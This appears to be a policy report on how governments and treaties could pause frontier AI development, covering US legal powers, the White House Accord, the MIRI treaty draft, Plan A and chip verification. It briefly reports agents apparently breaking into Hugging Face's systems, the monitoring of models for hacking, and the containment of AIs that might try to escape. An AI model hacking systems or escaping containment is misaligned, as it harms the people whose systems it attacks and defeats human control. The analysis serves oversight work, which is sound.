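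The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then ran more tests. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

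The government gave Anthropic a legal order but only made a request of OpenAI. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI could have refused in practice, but the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline. Spencer Fane's lawyers conclude that the threat of such directives makes the voluntary system coercive.

### Emergency powers, defence production and procurement

Besides imposing export controls, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The United States already uses the act to restrict some cloud services as part of its sanctions on Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", a protection for free expression that might cover an AI model's answers or even the model itself. It also requires a foreign connection, so it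 is poorly suited to restricting an American company that trains a model for its own use in an American data centre.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has no such requirement. It allows the president to put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the information power in a 2023 executive order that made developers report training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could revive the reporting rule quickly. Stopping a training run would take a much bolder reading of the act, for instance one that let the president allocate a company's data centres to defence work. Congress wrote the law to get things produced, so a judge might well object to using it to halt a company's work.

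As a customer, the government can require safety measures in its contracts or stop buying from a company. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a fairly good test of this leverage. In February, the Pentagon cut the company off and labelled it a supply chain risk, a step that Rozenshtein considers legally dubious and that Anthropic was still fighting in court in June. Anthropic released its two strongest models that month anyway, so a developer with enough private customers can evidently keep developing AI after losing the Pentagon's business.

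Congress could go further than these powers allow. For example, it could tax large training runs, which would slow them without forbidding them. In September the administration asked for promises instead.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they might hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board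 receives reports from all three layers and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is softer, since companies "will aim to" have it meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

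Under the accord, only the company can stop a model, and the government gains no power to step in. The auditor can report that the controls are failing, and the board committee could then hold the model back, but a board could already do that before the accord. Trump called the document "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the text mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei signed the accord but called it "a start".

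The accord could still be useful. A company whose auditor has warned the board in writing would find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident, at least if the warning comes out in court. But a company chooses its own auditor and can reasonably expect to be able to replace it the next year.

Embedded evaluators, the outsiders with employee-like access whom Amodei called for in September, should see more because they can follow a model through development instead of waiting for a finished version. Anthropic has since started working with some. Like the auditors, embedded evaluators have no authority to halt anything. A government that wanted to control a pause could make much better use of them if the law required them to report to an agency and empowered it to act on their findings.

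### What a law would have to add

To stop a training run, an American official would need a statute that covers development as well as exports and sales. The official's agency would have to know about a run before it ended, and be able to inspect the data centre and to order a halt within days. A court could review the order afterwards. Three proposals from 2026 would each supply part of this.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, comes closest to an emergency brake. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The sponsors had the attack on Hugging Face in mind. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time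 for a kill switch* (2026), on Lieu's website, argues that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. The bill's weakness is that the department would have to wait for a catastrophe, so it could not prevent the first one. Shutting down a dangerous model also would not by itself stop a company from training a stronger one.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This goes further than the conditional ban that campaigners want. Only Congress could lift a permanent ban, so no agency could quietly end it by declaring the danger over. The new department would still have to decide which training runs came too close to superintelligence, and those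 decisions would matter more to companies than the ban itself.

Amodei's proposal is milder and comes from a company that it would restrict. In June, shortly before the letter from Commerce, he had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. In November he set out what he called an early outline of a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

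1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier of AI

The first three would mainly give the government information. The speed limit matters most here, because it would restrict what a company does inside its own laboratory, where neither export controls nor a ban on releases applies. It would also be the hardest to write. Legislators could limit how much of the research AI does or how fast models improve, but either limit would need an agreed measure, and the company would hold most of the data. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to another proposed federal framework. It said that recursive self-improvement and loss of control had no agreed evaluation methods, and that the proposal left CAISI to develop them later with the companies it would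 be evaluating.

Amodei does not want these powers used to stop AI development entirely. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both proposals but doubts the plan's premise that careful management can make the risk acceptably small. If Mowshowitz is right, slowing development would only delay the danger, and the government would also need the power to stop development.

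### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union has written down more of these powers than the United States. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can tell the developer to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

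A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue, a serious sum but small compared with its spending commitments. A company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Unlike the recipient of Lutnick's letter, it can also read in advance which obligations it must meet and what the Commission may do.

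But the Commission's authority depends on the European market. The act generally doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on sale, or systems for military and national security purposes. The Commission may learn of a large training run in California through the duty to notify, but it has very little power over the developer if the model is never offered in Europe. The recall power, which is strongest against companies that need European customers, is weakest against a secret project.

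China's published rules have a similar limit. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must follow the state's content rules. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can order the company to suspend the service. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so on paper a developer can train any model in private.

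The Chinese government has more control over its companies than these rules suggest. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, they ordered app stores to remove its app. Neither case involved AI, but a government that can do this to two of its largest technology companies could probably halt a training run without waiting for a new law. It would face less resistance from courts and newspapers than the US government would, and foreigners would find it harder to tell whether the halt was real.

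### Where a national order stops working

One government's order does not bind developers in other countries. While Fable 5 was offline, Chinese companies and every American company except Anthropic could continue as before. The United States can slow foreign developers by restricting their supply of chips, and Amodei supports three bills meant to help restrain China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. But chip controls take effect gradually, and a rival can keep training on the chips it already has. How long an American lead would last during a pause therefore depends on how far behind the rival is and how soon anyone notices what it is doing.

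AI work can also move abroad. An American law can apply to an American company's foreign data centres, since the parent company is still subject to American courts. It is much harder to apply the law to a researcher who resigns and joins a foreign competitor, or to a new company founded in a country without a pause. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees from the best models would make it very difficult for American developers to attract the people they depend on. A long national pause could have the same effect on a larger scale, because ambitious researchers of any nationality might prefer to work where they could still build advanced AI.

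National powers are still useful despite these limits. The United States has such a large share of the leading developers that an American pause would slow frontier development, at least for a while, even if no other country joined. A treaty would also need national law behind it, because some government would have to send in the inspectors and punish a company that refused to stop. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the case for building this capacity now, while it is uncertain how powerful or dangerous AI will become. The June episode supports that case, because officials had no law designed for the purpose and used an export rule on military intelligence to deal with a disputed software flaw.

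A government can also exempt itself. The EU's act exempts military AI, and on 26 June the US government let American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure return to Mythos 5 while the general public still had no access to either model. That was sensible, because the defenders of power grids need good tools. But a government could give an equally sensible reason for letting its own military laboratory keep training during a pause. Other governments would then see that private companies had stopped training, but would have to guess what the laboratory was doing.

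## What would the United States and China have to agree?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, but they did not agree to slow AI development. Two research groups have written detailed proposals for an agreement that would. The proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, would ban the training of new frontier models, possibly for decades. The proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, would let AI become as capable as the best human experts and then hold it there until about 2040.

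### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. According to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. They described the dialogue slightly differently. The White House named it after "super intelligence" and promised another exchange by November, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November.

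The sentences announcing the channel do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Still, the channel could help in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that no one had ordered the attack. That would make a crisis less likely to escalate, but it would not limit what either country builds.

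*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said that it must develop under human control. Neither position is an offer to slow down. The American government has not been entirely consistent, though. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts that when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named two risks that needed the leaders' attention: the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway AI".

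The MIRI proposal includes a six-stage path from today's diplomacy to a full treaty. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In the second, the two governments would open secure communication channels, tell each other in confidence about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of very large training runs. Limits on training would come only in the third stage. So far the two governments have agreed to one item from the second stage and started a conversation that could lead to the others.

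### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a complete treaty in fifteen articles. They call their numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. The main limits apply to the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, the treaty would ban training.
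- For models that existed before the treaty, it would ban more than 10^23 operations of further training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 operations, they could train without telling anyone.

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes a model to pose systemic risk, and below the 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They instead chose a compute limit that they thought was safe with the methods of 2025, with some room for those methods to improve. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty would let people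 keep using them but stop developers from making large improvements to them.

Developers of medium-sized models would have to submit their training code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, would then have to approve the training in writing, and either could refuse. Companies in both countries would therefore need a foreign official's permission to train models well below today's frontier. Governments might find this harder to accept than the ban itself, because the ban gives foreign officials no discretion.

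The treaty would also cover chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters above this threshold might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

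The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, but two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model fairly easily, but would have to run it for years to train a forbidden one. A lower limit would slow undeclared training further, but inspectors would have to find many more small clusters, and Scher and colleagues already expect the limit of 16 to be difficult to enforce.

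### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on computing power will stop constraining developers if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A developer could then use 10^22 operations, too few to require reporting, to train a model as capable as one that needed 10^24 when the treaty began.

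Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size after the treaty took effect might give inspectors very little warning.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. better ways of training general AI systems
2. ways of training a model across scattered computers, outside monitored facilities
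3. improvements in manufacturing AI chips
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue. According to the paper, governments could keep track of the technical staff at the leading AI companies, because there are only about 5,000 of them and perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

The draft focuses on the training of new models and lets existing ones keep running, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very much. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive monitoring. That condition looks close to being met, since METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly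 with AI assistance. If the two countries signed the draft unchanged, the models already helping researchers would keep running, and inspectors would have to work out whether anyone was using them for forbidden research.

### Outsiders and the use of force

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the draft agreement is meant to cover every country, including those that never sign it.

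Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Countries that joined could buy chips and run them under supervision, which would give them a reason to sign. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities and could similarly admit inspectors to its chip factories.

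If a member suspected a violation, the response would escalate in roughly this order:

1. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. The treaty's council, made up at first of the United States and China, could demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions.
3. Members could restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
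4. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

Force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and a state using force would have to state publicly the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the treaty as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. But any member with credible evidence could act on its own judgment, and the council would review the action afterwards. In an emergency, the member could also skip the earlier steps.

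The definitions make this power broader than it sounds. Under the second article, members would assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. A country could therefore become a lawful target by training a model about the size of those that companies were giving away in 2025. The reason for this assumption is that nobody knows which training run would be the fatal one, but it means that the limits on computing power also determine when states may go to war.

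A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so in practice it would leave without the means to race. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads either to human extinction or to a permanent concentration of power. Its second scenario, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. *AI 2040* sets out a course called Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. The scenario assumes that the American government makes wise decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

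In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that prevents a superintelligence from arriving in 2030. AI continues to improve until the mid-2030s, when it matches the top human experts. The two countries then pause AI development until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by a blogger who helped write the scenario, describes how an agreement would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba continue to train models there, below a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate.

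The proposal would pause AI development at the level of top human experts, on the view that people could still contain such systems but not superintelligence. Guards and monitoring software would keep the expert-level AIs inside secure data centres even if some wanted to escape. During the pause, huge numbers of these AIs would work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If they failed, the pause could continue beyond 2040.

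In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, reduced the plan to four principles. The first two are to buy time and to make AI research completely open. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep conversations with customers private. Outsiders could then check whether a company was taking risks or giving its AI hidden loyalties.

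Third, AI should spread widely. If research were open and there were no sudden leaps, other companies and countries could catch up with the leaders, and no small group would have the only powerful AI. Countries other than the United States and China would eventually join the arrangement. They would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers who do not really vote.

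The last principle is that the parties should be able to undo the deal's effects. Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, so by the time a deal collapsed, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began. To prevent this compute overhang, Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if the deal broke down and putting each side's newest computers where the other could reach them.

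### How much could a cheat gain?

The AI Futures Project expects about 98.5 percent of existing chips to be found and assumes that China hides the rest. It calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. In one version of the scenario, China hides the equivalent of 500,000 H100s when the world has about 200 million, about half of them used for AI research. The secret project would then have one chip for every 200 in open research. The AI Futures Project gives it less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win.

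That estimate supports the plan, but it does not show that China would comply. China could gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project never won, because its signature would have slowed the United States. Beijing would have to compare cheating with complying, weighing the chance of being caught and what it would then lose. The threat to its new data centres helps deter cheating, since China could lose far more computing power than it had hidden.

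The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments did adopt it. He compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considered every alternative worse.

Timing is another problem. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so he gives about an even chance that this happens before a deal in 2029. If it does, the two governments would have to negotiate the terms of a slowdown while AI was improving faster than ever.

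### Comparing the two proposals

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | New frontier models and most research that would lead to them | At first only the fastest progress, and from the mid-2030s anything beyond top human experts |
| How long | No fixed end, potentially decades | Superintelligence waits until 2040 or later |
| Who is inside | The United States and China lead, and the limits apply to everyone | The United States and China first, then other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain |
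| Research | Restricted | Published |
| Force | Any member may attack a violator as a last resort | The new data centres are destroyed if the deal fails |

The two groups disagree mainly about which failure is more likely. Scher and colleagues fear that developers will pass the point of no return without noticing, so they would halt development well before it. The AI Futures Project worries more that the deal will collapse before anyone has made use of it. Astral Codex Ten compares such a deal to arms control. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI treaty is likely to last only a decade or two, a plan that needs more time than that is risky.

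The MIRI group replies that a treaty allowing a long halt also allows a short one, since leaders can lift the halt early if alignment turns out to be easy. That is a good argument for leaving the end date open, but it does not make the treaty more durable, because a country that has given up more AI progress has more to gain by leaving.

Plan A does not reject the stricter approach. It outlines several alternatives, which Timewell summarises, including sabotaging China's AI programme, spending part of the American lead on safety, racing at full speed, and an indefinite halt called Plan S. When a reader argued for something closer to Plan S, the AI Futures Project replied that it was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A."

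### Should research be secret or open?

The limits on research are probably the easiest part of the MIRI draft to attack, because they would make it a crime to pursue certain ideas, and governments are not good at judging which ideas are dangerous. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say that superintelligence cannot be prevented otherwise. They cite American nuclear law, under which information about atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. This precedent is weaker than it looks. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this kind of secrecy violates free speech.

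Plan A attracts the opposite complaint, that if companies published everything, somebody might discover and release a method efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. The AI Futures Project answered one critic that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy could also make the deal less stable, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

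The plan relies on both openness and regulation to slow research. Openness is expected to help because a company would invest less in discoveries that its rivals could copy at once. But publishing also attracts researchers who want recognition, and Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

Another critic doubted that regulators could manage it. He imagined officials in Washington trying to decide whether an Indian company's new training data had made its model dangerously smarter, while other companies copied the technique. He thought such regulation might at best halve the speed of progress. He instead wanted the two countries to destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips, and estimated that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years.

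The AI Futures Project said this might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a drawback. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips might be enough to win if everyone else had destroyed theirs, but it would matter little in a world with hundreds of millions of chips.

Limits on chips look easier to enforce than limits on research, because inspectors can count machines but cannot be sure what a small group of researchers has discussed. Chip limits still need some restraint on research to last, and neither proposal offers a reliable way to achieve it.

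### What would the world give up?

A halt would delay whatever good more capable AI might do, a drawback that Scher and colleagues accept. Under their treaty, people could continue to use existing models, and the treaty's technical staff could exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical software, even above 10^24 operations. Their case gets some support from Kokotajlo, who wants AI to go much further but thinks that even if it stayed at its present level, its spread over the next 20 years would change society as much as the internet did.

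In Plan A's scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Governments pay everyone a dividend from the proceeds. Astral Codex Ten argues that enthusiasts for rapid progress should like the plan, because even its slowed progress is faster than they imagine rapid progress to be.

These figures come from the paper's own economic model, and no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast. If they are right, the plan would also be harder to carry out. Two rivals would have to keep to a delicate agreement while most of their citizens lost their jobs, and an economy that doubled every year would soon create new military advantages to argue about. The plan therefore includes a cap on economic growth, which the two governments would also have to negotiate and enforce.

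### Why would either country sign?

Both groups answer that leaders would sign if they understood the danger. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, but argue that even a 10 percent risk of extinction should persuade them. That is a reason for leaders to agree but weak evidence that they will, particularly when an American president calls the danger a hoax.

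The AI Futures Project gives a more practical explanation of why China would agree. It says Chinese leaders have similar fears about losing control and, because they are behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The earlier race example, in which safe AI is worth 100, shows how much being behind matters. Suppose both governments expect the United States to win 80 of the 100 in a race, but a deal would split the prize equally. If the deal has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, as Kokotajlo estimates for Plan A, it would be worth 42.5 to each country.

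China's expected payoff from racing is at most 20, so it would prefer the deal even if racing were perfectly safe. The United States would prefer the deal only if it thought the chance of surviving a race was below about 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but whatever the exact figures, the country that is ahead would need to fear a race much more than its rival would before preferring a tie.

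The United States could be harder to persuade than China, although Washington opponents of a deal often warn that China would never agree. Anthropic, for example, calls American limits on chip sales to China "incredibly successful" and wants to tighten them. Anyone who believes the limits are working will think a deal leaving the two countries tied gives up a lead that the United States could keep.

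China has its own reasons for suspicion. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in which its author told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build cooperation on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An official who sees arms control as something the weaker side signed before it collapsed will want more than a promise of equal treatment. Access to advanced chips would be more convincing, and both proposals would let members buy them under supervision.

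Kokotajlo thinks Americans also have a domestic reason to want a deal. Superintelligent AI could help a president become a dictator, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons, or it could let a few executives dominate the country. This argument might persuade people who neither fear China nor believe that AI could kill everyone, but it is less likely to persuade a president who expects to control the AI.

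He has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He thinks this would set the United States back less than it seems, because Chinese developers build largely on American work and would slow down too. A national law could therefore come before a treaty. The gap between the countries would still shrink if Chinese developers slowed less than American ones, so the United States would need to know fairly soon whether China was following.

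### Would anyone use force against a nuclear power?

The MIRI draft depends on the belief that other states would ultimately destroy a data centre to stop a violation. Scher and colleagues state this openly because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. They expect leaders who understood the danger to accept limited strikes, and they list cases of states using force to stop weapons programmes. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

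None of those targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. The record suggests that states sometimes attack a country that is trying to build a dangerous weapon, but become much more cautious once it can retaliate.

The United States and China can both already retaliate against a strike. Under the draft, members would promise not to treat a properly limited strike as an act of aggression, but either government seems unlikely to keep that promise while foreign missiles are hitting its territory. The threat of a strike is more believable against a smaller country without nuclear weapons, so the two powers could probably enforce the limits on others more firmly than on each other.

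Both groups suggest ways to make an attack unnecessary. Scher and colleagues say the two countries could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could also be designed to stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, or the most important computers could sit in a third country. They left these options out of the draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum. Plan A makes the vulnerability of new data centres part of the deal from the start.

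A threat to use a switch or attack an exposed data centre is more believable than a threat to bomb Beijing or Virginia, because carrying it out need not kill anyone. But each country would have to give a rival the power to cripple a large part of its economy, and the rival could use that power in a dispute unrelated to AI. None of these measures would affect hidden chips, so they would work only if the other side found the secret project in time.

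## Could cheating be caught in time?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The Biological Weapons Convention gave foreign inspectors no right to investigate. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in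 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

An AI pause would fail if detection took that long. A country that secretly resumed development might pull ahead within a year or two, so its rival would have to find out within months. AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one respect. Frontier development needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, while a weapons laboratory can use much the same equipment as a vaccine factory.

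### What inspectors would need to know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

1. Did a country use its declared chips for the jobs it declared?
2. Did those jobs follow the rules?
3. Did its known data centres run any other large jobs?
4. Does it have data centres that nobody knows about?

A country that cheats needs to get past only the weakest check, so even perfect inspections of known sites would achieve little if it could hide another site. Baker and colleagues focus on activity that uses thousands of chips for several months. Their methods would not necessarily detect the much smaller clusters that the MIRI draft also covers.

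### Counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the chips and lost chips are hard to find. Each country would register its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would count the chips, check the identities of a random sample, and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed between visits. They could also follow new chips from the factory.

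These checks would show that the declared chips were still in place, but would miss any that a country left off the original list. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without a central register. A government would also have to reveal where its data centres are, which could make them easier to attack. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

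Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. A quick reply would show that the chip was near the server. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated this on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Amodei supports, would use location checks to combat smuggling, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

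The weakness is the secret digital key that each chip uses to prove its identity. A state that extracted the key could make another computer answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could resist such an attack by a leading state. The idea has also caused friction. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives over American tracking plans and alleged security risks in the company's H20 chips. A government that buys a chip able to report its location to Washington will wonder whether it can report other information too.

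### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. The most direct way to find out is to have developers declare each large job and inspectors rerun random parts of it on other computers. If the results matched, the declaration would probably be true, though a developer might be able to fake results for a job it never ran.

To rerun a job, inspectors need the developer's code, data and model weights. Scher and Thiergart say governments might guard these as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the tests in a data centre that both sides help to secure. The inspecting country would supply and run the machines, while the inspected country would control the building and make sure little more than a "pass" or "fail" got out.

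The AI chips could instead keep their own records. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for every job. This would give inspectors the fullest view of all, but only if the inspected country couldn't tamper with the chip. Current chips already have versions of these features, but with a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own versions and those of its competitor AMD. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s would cost about $120 billion.

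Inspectors could avoid trusting the chips by attaching their own devices. A network tap would copy a sample of the data passing between chips for analysts to compare with the declared job. A power meter would help them estimate how much work the chips had done and whether the declared jobs accounted for all of it. But taps that captured all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips, and power readings are imprecise. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could disguise training as ordinary use of a model by accepting, for example, a 20 percent slowdown. The inspected country would also worry that the devices were being used to spy on it. To reassure it, both sides could approve the design and take apart randomly chosen devices.

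Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a cruder method. Large training runs need chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text needs very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could check the cables through visits and cameras, without seeing any code. The limits would block some harmless uses, such as generating video, and a new training method that needed less communication could defeat them.

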